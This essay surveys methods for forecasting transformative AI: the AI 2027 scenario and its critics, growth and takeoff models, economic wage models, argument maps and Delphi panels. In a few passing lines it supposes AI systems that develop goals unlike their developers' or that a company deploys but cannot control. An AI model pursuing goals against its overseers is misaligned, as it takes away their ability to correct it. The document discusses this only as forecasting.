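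AI 2027 is accompanied by five research supplements, on computing power, security, the date of superhuman coding, the speed of takeoff and the goals AI systems might have. For computing power, the team more or less made the forecast first and then illustrated it in the story, and the numbers were easy to adjust later. But Lifland told Filan that the story's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that the forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. Anyone who writes scenarios this way will have the same problem, because a late change to an early step can invalidate everything after it.

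### How literally should readers take the date?

*AI 2027* describes itself as the team's best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ by years, since a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which is a noticeably weaker claim than a best guess. The team endorsed the order of events and the general shape of the story more firmly than the dates.

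Choosing the most likely event at each step also produces a scenario that is calmer than the period will probably be, a problem Lifland raised himself. Suppose every month carries a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always picks the most likely option will never include one, yet the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%. Lifland suspects that the team should have included more surprises, though each one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

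### Ten steps at 90%

The main objection to a scenario forecast is that its probability shrinks with every added step. If each step has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, a ten-step story has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of coming true, and a twenty-step story has about a 12% chance. A story can therefore be unlikely even when every step in it is highly likely. AI 2027 has many more than twenty steps, and some are far less likely than 90%. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals that its AI systems develop.

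The result depends heavily on the estimate for each step. At 95% per step, the chance of all ten rises to about 60%. The result also applies only to the complete sequence. Suppose the first three steps are enough to produce superhuman AI, while the other seven concern thefts, votes and treaties. At 90% per step, the chance of superhuman AI is then at least 0.9^3, or about 73%, because it could also arrive by other routes. The arithmetic is a good reason not to expect this exact future, but it is little help in estimating the chance of superhuman AI until the critic works out which steps that outcome depends on.

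Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that many of the scenario's details will be wrong. They argue that vague claims about the future are hard to dispute, while a concrete story lets critics point to the step they reject and lets everyone check later who was right. To encourage such criticism, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Some critics responded with concrete predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

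This is a good defence of the story's usefulness, but it doesn't make the story any more likely. It also depends on critics writing alternatives, and Lifland told Filan that he was disappointed by how few good ones people had written, given the attention the scenario received. He also said that many readers fixed on the year in the title. Readers who never study the supplements may be misled too, since vivid detail can make a story feel more probable when it should make it feel less so. The authors added a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more certain than they were.

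The journalist Jasmine Sun, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, described scenario forecasting as a method for both "truth-seeking and advocacy". These aims can conflict, because a writer who wants people to act has a reason to keep a gripping step in the scenario even when a duller one is more likely.

### The model behind the date

The most detailed criticism concerned the forecast of when AI would automate coding, because the rest of the takeoff depends on it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its models uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. The best system in early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of roughly 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80% of the time at tasks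 that take a skilled person about that long.

Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on tests of this kind. If a working year has 2,000 hours, ten years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, which takes about 16 doublings. The model's central estimate for the current doubling time was 4.5 months. At a constant rate, 16 doublings would take 72 months and end in 2031. But the forecasters gave substantial weight to growth that accelerates, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The total then becomes

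4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months,

which ends in spring 2028. (The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, among other things, so its dates differ from these.) Under the accelerating assumption even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, and it hardly matters whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years or ten thousand.

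In a long critique published in 2025, the blogger titotal argued that neither the data nor the reasons given adequately supported this acceleration. Titotal also showed that a graph the team had shared did not match a typical run of its own model, and that two parts of the forecast were hard to reconcile. The team conceded that the graph was misleading and dropped one of its arguments for acceleration. Lifland told Filan that titotal and an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had made some good points about the model, but he rejected the broader claim that such exercises have little value.

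Some of the changes were large. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that a coding error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Halfway between a speed-up of 1.1 times and one of 8.5 times, the model should have used 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06. That error alone brought the median date forward by about nine months. Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025 in response to feedback:

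| Median year for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates for the project, and its three forecasters put the arrival of the superhuman coder six years later than the story does. The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI reaches a top score on a set of research-engineering tests, then adds the time needed to get from those tests to real work. FutureSearch expected AI to handle longer tasks slightly sooner than Lifland did. But it allowed 11 months for AI to learn to cope with large, complicated codebases,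 compared with his three, and about 18 months for it to learn to work without outside feedback, compared with his six. FutureSearch defended its longer estimate in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects more generally to the gaps model, arguing that people are bad at knowing what a task requires and keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply to the post accepted the warning but argued that earlier tests had been more obviously far from real coding work. FutureSearch's longer estimates already allow for some of this. They include nearly 15 months for gaps nobody has thought of, compared with five and a half months in Lifland's.

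After this criticism, Lifland came to rely more on acceleration. He gave it 45% in April 2025 and about 90% in the replacement model released that December. He argues that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and steady doubling can never reach infinity. If the premise is right, growth must accelerate at some point, but the argument does not establish whether that point comes in 2027 or 2050. Lifland calls the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations. He set it mainly by judging how much harder some jumps in task length are than others. A reader with different intuitions about those jumps can accept all of METR's measurements and still reject the date.

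### The authors grade themselves

Kokotajlo had used the method once before, in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI that he published in August 2021. The story's reputation gave *AI 2027* much of its authority, and Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* called the earlier forecast "shockingly accurate". According to *AI 2027*, the story correctly predicted step-by-step reasoning by models, the use of more computing power to produce each answer, American controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *AI 2027* also says that the story got many things wrong.

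The list of Kokotajlo's successful predictions is impressive, but it doesn't show what share of his predictions came true. Judging his forecast would also require counting the failures and finding out how many of the successes other well-informed people expected in 2021. Kokotajlo also became known partly because his forecast did well, while most people who wrote worse ones have been forgotten.

The newer scenario has had a stricter test. In February 2026 AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how quickly each quantity had moved compared with the story, and concluded that progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results were these:

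| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Averaging by category is sensible, and it gives the least favorable of the three figures.

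Time horizons were harder to score. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that fits the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had shared, which contained the error. The 1.04 figure is the fairer measure of the model, while 0.66 is the fairer measure of what the team told the public, because readers in April 2025 had seen the graph.

The prediction for AI's effect on research speed scored poorly, and much of the shortfall comes from a correction to the starting estimate. According to a comment from the AI Futures Project, its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The project has since lowered that estimate, and now puts the speed-up at the end of 2025 at about the level it had first estimated for the beginning of the year.

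Most of the story's descriptive claims also held up, though some were easy to predict. For example, the authors admit that their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. The narrow lead between companies matters because a company that is two months ahead has little time to slow down before a domestic rival overtakes it. The claims that make the story alarming remain untested. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade claims about whether a model shares its developers' goals until something goes wrong. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than its later ones.

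All these grades come from people with a stake in the result. Independent assessments are scarce and less complete. The blog Second Thoughts published one, but the discussion beneath it relied on the authors' own scores, and one author corrected readers' interpretations of the figures for revenue and research speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more detached, but it covers forecasters in general. It found that they had overestimated progress on benchmarks, but argued against reading much into this. In one survey that the AI Futures Project cites, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The scenario erred in the same directions as these respondents on both measures, so its errors there probably reveal little about scenario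 writing in particular.

### The dates move both ways

The scenario runs to the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65% of its pace, the same events would take 33 / 0.65, or about 51 months, and end in mid-2029. The authors expected a little more delay because growth in computing power and research staff should slow, and they placed the whole takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They later put the pace closer to 75%, and in August 2026 at 70 to 90%. Dividing the 33 months by the newer range puts the end of the takeoff between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

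Their personal forecasts have also moved in both directions. Between the scenario's release and early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI better than top experts at essentially all mental work moved from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's moved from around 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of such AI by the end of 2027, and the year each considered most likely had barely changed.

In the spring of 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, explaining that AI coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Part of the change came from new measurements and part from judgement. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one. Without any new data on time horizons, that shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or seven months at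 the original doubling time of 4.5 months. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but frequent revisions make it harder to hold anyone to a particular date, so it is useful that the dates in the published story are fixed.

### A slower path

In the same month as AI 2027, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which became the scenario's best-known rival. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and over decades, because a new method has to become a useful product and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took a generation or more to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

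The two accounts disagree most sharply about AI research itself. In the scenario, OpenBrain is the most important user of its own systems. It can use them to build better ones without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to adopt anything, so slow adoption elsewhere does not prevent the takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have to show that research also depends on slow processes outside the laboratory, such as experiments and feedback from real use. Their essay describes a general pattern and gives few dates, so it avoids the problem that each added step makes a scenario less likely. But this also means that nobody can calculate its pace the way the AI Futures Project calculated the pace of its scenario.

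Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against planning around one path. They prefer measures, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, that help or at least do no harm even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Governments that expect a rapid takeoff might instead restrict powerful models to a few trusted companies. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, that policy would concentrate power and weaken the many defenders who could have used the same models to find and fix problems.

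Planners can follow that advice and still use a detailed story. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for rapid AI progress as one contingency among others, as they do for a crisis over Taiwan, without settling on one date. They suggest deciding in advance which events would force a rethink, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own or AI automating more than half of AI research. In *AI 2027*, both happen before the committee votes.

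## How do mathematical models turn assumptions into scenarios?

To build a scenario with a mathematical model, a modeller fixes the equations, chooses values for the uncertain inputs, and has a computer calculate what follows. Changing a date or another input produces a new scenario in a few seconds, whereas moving the date in a story such as AI 2027 requires a lot of rewriting. The model's scenario is less detailed than a story and leaves out events such as espionage and committee votes. But every step has a stated cause, and a reader who doubts an assumption can change the number and run the model again.

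### One equation, three futures

The timelines model behind AI 2027 gave a lot of weight to the idea that each doubling would be quicker than the last. A growth model can supply a reason for such acceleration, or a reason to doubt it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

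growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable system. R is research effort, and k sets the starting pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, so doubling R multiplies A's growth rate by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

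With a fixed number of human researchers, only the second effect operates and growth slows down. Now suppose AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Take λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.7 through extra effort and divides it by 2^0.5 through extra difficulty. The net effect is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. Swap the two exponents and it takes about 15% more. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives these futures:

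| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% less time | 5.8 years |
| 0 | the same time | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 15% more time | 20.2 years |

The tenth doubling takes about three and a half months in the top row and about three and a half years in the bottom one. For the top row, the equation also implies infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. This is physically impossible, so the equation must fail at some point, but nothing in it shows when.

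Past data can help estimate the exponents. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort kept rising, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. In that case, λ/β equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, both measured in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold, so a rough figure for the growth of effort is threefold a year. The estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year (for the main stage of training at the largest scale) to tenfold (for the whole process of building a model), with threefold in between. At 2.5-fold, λ/β is 0.83 and progress fizzles out. At threefold, it is 1.0 and progress holds steady, and at tenfold, it is 2.1 and progress accelerates sharply.

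Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes the evidence to suggest that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it already does. They drop the assumption that research effort rises one for one with efficiency, and calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what AI systems can do, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Using engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual increase has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen next.

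### What the equation leaves out

The simple model treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a smaller number of strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Progress in efficiency alone would be like adding more students, because AI would do more of the tasks it can already do without becoming able to do new ones.

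Researchers also need chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not feed into a public product, and 10% to final training runs. If experiments are the scarce input, doubling a company's AI researchers mostly means they wait longer to run them. Data can also run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both constraints as factors that could slow software progress.

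Some improvements have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however capable the AI working on it. A company could therefore grow quickly while AI solves such problems, then stall. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where success is easy to check, but hardly better at most other work. The growth rate of A would then rise sharply with little effect on the economy.

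At least one omission makes the equation too pessimistic. It holds the supply of chips fixed, but a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips.

Even a perfect record of A would not be enough to determine which row of the table describes the real world. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, for instance because spending is rising, and that a system can begin to amplify its own progress before that progress visibly speeds up.

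### A date from the brain

An older model shows how much a forecast can change when its inputs change. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report known as Biological Anchors for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using reference points such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and projected when developers would be able to afford that much. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later.

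Sarma and colleagues write that algorithms improved and training runs grew faster than the original estimates assumed, and that analyses with newer trend data now give central dates around 2030. They add that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to the biological inputs can shift the date by decades.

The size of the shift also depends on how fast the computing power available to developers grows, adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose the true requirement is 100 times lower than the estimate. If this adjusted computing power grows tenfold every two years, the date moves four years earlier. If it grows tenfold every ten years, the date moves twenty years earlier. A planner who in 2020 had noted the growth rates the report assumed, and not just the date of 2050, could have seen within a year or two that the date was likely to move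 earlier.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority, so the dates are for what AI could do in the economy and don't include the time firms would actually take to adopt it. Davidson calls the period between these two points takeoff, although most authors use the word for what comes after human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues describe his model as if it also used the word in that later sense.

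The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the product of three quantities: the quality of the software, the computing power a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then built up his estimate in stages:

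| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows tenfold every two years, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Human investment modelled in more detail, with bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and the economy | 5 |
| All inputs vary at random within plausible ranges | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The largest drop is from 12 years to 5. Two people who disagree about takeoff can therefore focus mainly on how much AI speeds up the rest of the research once it can do part of it, and leave the price of chips for later.

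For the last two rows, Davidson used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer runs the model many times, drawing a new value for every uncertain input each time, so that each run is a possible future. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The fastest runs tend to be those in which AGI is fairly easy to build. In that case, the gap between 20% and 100% cannot be very large, and the biggest training runs will still be using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so developers can cross most of the gap just by spending more. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, because progress can be gradual the whole way and still be terrifyingly fast.

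Davidson adjusted the simulation's results by eye to allow for sudden breakthroughs and delays in deployment, neither of which the model represents well. This kept the median at three years but widened the spread to a range of under 0.3 years to over 20. The model also assumes that developers reach AGI by scaling up and improving existing methods. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own values on a website, but no setting represents the possibility that these methods never lead to AGI.

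Davidson also ran his model with Cotra's estimates of how much computing power AGI needs, and got a median date of 2043, compared with 2053 in her model. His model allows for larger budgets, for AI speeding up its own development, and for companies running huge numbers of copies. Since both models used the same estimates of the computing power needed, the ten-year difference came from the equations alone.

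### GATE and the workers who move

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, links AI investment and economic output in a feedback loop. One part converts investment into effective compute. A second converts effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can do and a number of "digital workers" to do them. A third combines their work with human labour and other capital to calculate output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change the computing power that full automation requires, how far AI can substitute for scarce human labour, the returns on research and the cost of expanding quickly. Under some settings growth keeps accelerating, and under others a scarce input holds it back.

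GATE's users also choose what happens to people whose tasks AI takes over. Either they all move to tasks AI cannot yet do, or they leave work for good. This choice can greatly change the results even when the technology is the same. In an extreme example, ten workers each do one of ten tasks, and their firm needs all ten tasks for every unit it makes. AI then takes over nine of the tasks at almost no cost. Output rises tenfold if the nine displaced workers can all move to the remaining task, but it does not rise at all if they leave, because one person still does that task. Real economies lie somewhere in between, and GATE uses the two extremes partly to keep the analysis simple.

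GATE assumes an ideal planner who invests whatever is best for consumption over the long run. Real investors are less sure of the future and cannot capture every benefit of their research, so they would probably invest less. The model has optional settings for both problems. It leaves out data shortages, new kinds of task, and technical progress unrelated to AI. It also treats the population as one representative household, so it is more useful for studying total output than how it is distributed.

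### Why wages can rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages directly. They divide all human work into small tasks, ordered by how much computing power a machine would need to do each one. Machines can do every task up to a certain threshold, which rises as technology improves. The economy needs all the tasks, so people who can do what machines cannot are valuable as long as they are scarce.

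At the start of the simulations, machines can do about 61% of tasks, and the economy has 4.6 units of capital (machines, buildings and so on) for each unit of labour. Workers stay scarce as long as the automated share of tasks is below 4.6 / (4.6 + 1), or about 82%. Above that share, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some of them have to take work a machine could do, and competition pulls everyone's pay down until a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. With these starting values, the wage is about 1.4 at first and 0.5 after it collapses, a fall of almost two-thirds.

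The 82% is not fixed, because people save and build more machines. More capital makes labour scarce again and pushes the threshold up. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh run under four assumptions about the list of tasks:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The list has no end, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost in line with output |
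| Baseline AGI | The list ends, and machines reach the end in 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | The same, in 5 years | The same growth, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Grows with capital and slower automation after the first burst | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

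In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek names the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between the scenarios. Whether task complexity has an upper limit is close to a philosophical question. Korinek and Suh think it might, because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. But they also see reasons it might not, partly because people may want human priests and judges however good the machines are.

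Even if the list of tasks never ends, wages depend on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, long-run wage growth is 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks annually. At 9%, wage growth reaches 18% a year because abundant capital makes each worker more productive. At 15%, it falls to 6%, and above 18% wages collapse. So whether faster automation is good for wages in this model depends on how fast it already is.

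One extension adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals, with a 10% share of output. Wages then peak after about ten years and eventually collapse even under business as usual, because the shortage limits how much capital is worth building. In another extension, AI also automates research, which raises the returns to both labour and capital. With enough automation, output approaches infinity in finite time, as software efficiency does in the top row of the first table.

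The 18% growth rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario depends on the values chosen for the model's inputs. The formula subtracts the discount rate and depreciation from the productivity of capital, then divides the result by a number for how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With the values in their 2024 parameter table, that is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18. If the productivity of capital were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. Korinek and Suh call their simulations an illustration, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the baseline scenario, including the 18% growth rate, as one of five paths for the world economy. Another of its paths, suggested by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden human extinction, follows the same baseline until 2030 and drops to zero in 2031.

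### Economic scenarios since 2025

Economists have kept adding models, and they still disagree about wages. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does everything that growth depends on. Wages in the model settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person's skills. Labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero, as it does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, but total wages end up no lower than before AGI. Labour's share can fall without workers becoming poorer. For example, if output grows tenfold while total wages rise by half, a labour share of 60% becomes 9%. The paper also reports that Charles Jones, in a survey of AI scenarios, finds that growth can become explosive when AI automates most tasks, including research, but that the result depends on which bottlenecks remain.

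All of these results treat labour as one thing. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides it into three kinds and assumes that building AI takes labour. In its model, pay falls for people whom AI can replace, because they compete with AI on price. Pay grows faster than the economy for those who help to build AI and work alongside it, and grows at the same rate as the economy for the remaining workers. The average wage could therefore rise while a large group of workers earned less.

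Who owns the machines can matter more than how fast the economy grows. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), inequality rises for a while and then falls back as long as the economy still needs human thinking. Once it no longer does, growth accelerates. In the paper's most pessimistic scenario, a growing share of the economy goes to the AI itself, and people gain little or nothing from the rise in total output.

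*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys much of this literature and calls the paths for output "radically assumption-sensitive", which seems right. In nearly all of the models, though, the outcome depends on whether some necessary task or resource stays scarce after AI arrives, and on who supplies it.

### Mapping arguments instead of quantities

Some disagreements about AI have no obvious unit of measurement. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022) models arguments by mapping linked claims about how advanced AI might cause harm. An arrow in this map means that one claim, if true, is a reason to believe another, whereas an arrow in the diagrams of Cunningham and colleagues shows by what percentage a 1% rise in one quantity raises another.

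A made-up example has three claims: AI will take over AI research, one company will pull far ahead, and that company will deploy a system it cannot control. Someone who rejects the first claim has less reason to accept the second, and so less reason to worry about the third. But the second could still be true for another reason, such as a government giving one company most of the country's chips, and a good map would show that route too. To get a scenario, the user decides which starting claims hold and follows the arrows from them.

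This kind of map can help two people who disagree about a conclusion find the earlier premise on which they differ, but it doesn't give a date or a growth rate. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the arrows, and a missing arrow is harder to spot than a wrong number because nothing on the page looks odd.

### If nobody can measure the inputs, why run the model?

An obvious objection to the numerical models is that their results depend on inputs nobody can measure. Sarma and colleagues say that two highly uncertain inputs, the rate and the limit of AI's automation of research tasks, dominate the output of Davidson's model. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the numbers needed for their own condition. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI to do research, and an attempt to estimate how easily researchers can make up for scarce computing power had been inconclusive.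 Running a simulation thousands of times does not solve this problem, because the resulting percentiles still summarise the modeller's guesses, even though they look like measurements.

Defenders of the models reply that people who refuse to write down their assumptions still have them. Sarma and colleagues think Davidson's work is valuable mainly because it sets out what anyone must assume to predict a takeoff, and shows that the result depends largely on the speed of automation, which people disagree about. This helps researchers decide what to study. Cunningham and colleagues have used the gaps in their own work to list figures that companies could publish, such as how research spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI.

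Letting users change a model's inputs works well when they disagree with its numbers, but much less well when they disagree with its equations. No input on Davidson's website can express the view that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, so a sceptic who uses the site could easily appear to hold an extreme view about chips instead. Davidson's date and Cotra's differ by a decade, which illustrates that the equations can matter as much as the inputs. A user who wants a fair range of scenarios should therefore run at least two models built on different ideas. Independent checks of the code would also help, but Sarma and colleagues found no systematic independent replication of either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

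## What do expert panels, role-play and public writing exercises add?

Several inputs to the takeoff models have never been measured, so modellers have to rely on judgement. Researchers have tried to collect that judgement more systematically by surveying experts, asking people to play ministers and company executives, and inviting members of the public to write about the future. Much of what these exercises produce is evidence about the participants, though it often looks like a forecast.

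### How a Delphi study runs

RAND developed the Delphi method for pooling expert opinion. Panel members answer in rounds, and between rounds the organisers send them a summary that names no one and usually gives the median answer, the spread and the main reasons for the answers. The organisers end the study when the answers settle. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's view from counting for more than a junior colleague's.

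Suppose five experts estimate when AI will do most hospital paperwork, and answer 2028, 2030, 2031, 2035 and 2060. The expert who said 2060 explains that the law makes a named clinician responsible for every record. In the next round the answers are 2029, 2033, 2036, 2038 and 2055, which moves the median from 2031 to 2036. The panel may have learned something about the law, or some members may have disliked being far from the group. The numbers would be the same either way, so finding out which happened requires reading the written reasons.

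An unusual answer may be the most useful one to a scenario writer, because it brings in a cause that everyone else missed, but a process that works towards agreement can easily lose it. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) lists hidden minority views among the weaknesses of Delphi studies, along with panellists who drop out between rounds. A team building a set of scenarios needs these outlying views. Losing them matters less when the aim is a single central story, as in *Brace for Impact* (2024), which uses a Delphi process to build one scenario of AI and geopolitics up to 2040.

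The Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method dating from 1970, suits questions with no single correct answer, so its organisers look for the full range of positions and the assumptions behind each. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used it in 2024 to study the future of AI regulation in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). Their panel rated possible developments separately for likelihood and desirability. One was that the EU would create citizen panels or other new ways for the public to help govern AI.

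Panellists' ratings of desirability and probability often differed. For example, they rated greater citizen participation as more desirable than likely. They also broadly agreed that whether European AI law stays useful will depend more on how well authorities enforce it than on its technical details. A hopeful scenario needs to explain what changed to bring about outcomes that panellists wanted but thought less likely. Scenario writers could also use the view on enforcement to describe two futures that have the same laws but differ in how well authorities enforce them.

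Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to join the panel, but only 29 took part, 12 of them in both rounds. In the first round, eight of the 22 respondents (36%) expected AI to transform society within two decades, and four (18%) expected the risks to be extreme. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

The study also departed from the standard Delphi method. The organisers gave the panel only general findings from the first round, let new experts join for the second, and asked mostly different questions. These choices made sense because the organisers wanted a wide range of views and had collected more text than a panel could reasonably read. But as a result, readers cannot see whether opinions changed in response to arguments, which is the main advantage of a Delphi study over an ordinary survey.

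Several panellists said near-term harms to society worried them more than long-term existential risk. Kilian and colleagues, who recruited partly at conferences on existential risk, would probably have heard something different. A larger panel's answers still depend on who is recruited, but small differences become easier to interpret. In June 2026 a team led by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks.

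Most Delphi studies of AI are narrower and cover its use in one sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. A 2025 review in *Futures* by Alon and colleagues covered 13 Delphi studies on AI. Ojanen and colleagues cite that review when they write that very few such studies, if any, have dealt with specific ways of governing AI.

### Five scenarios and 164 researchers

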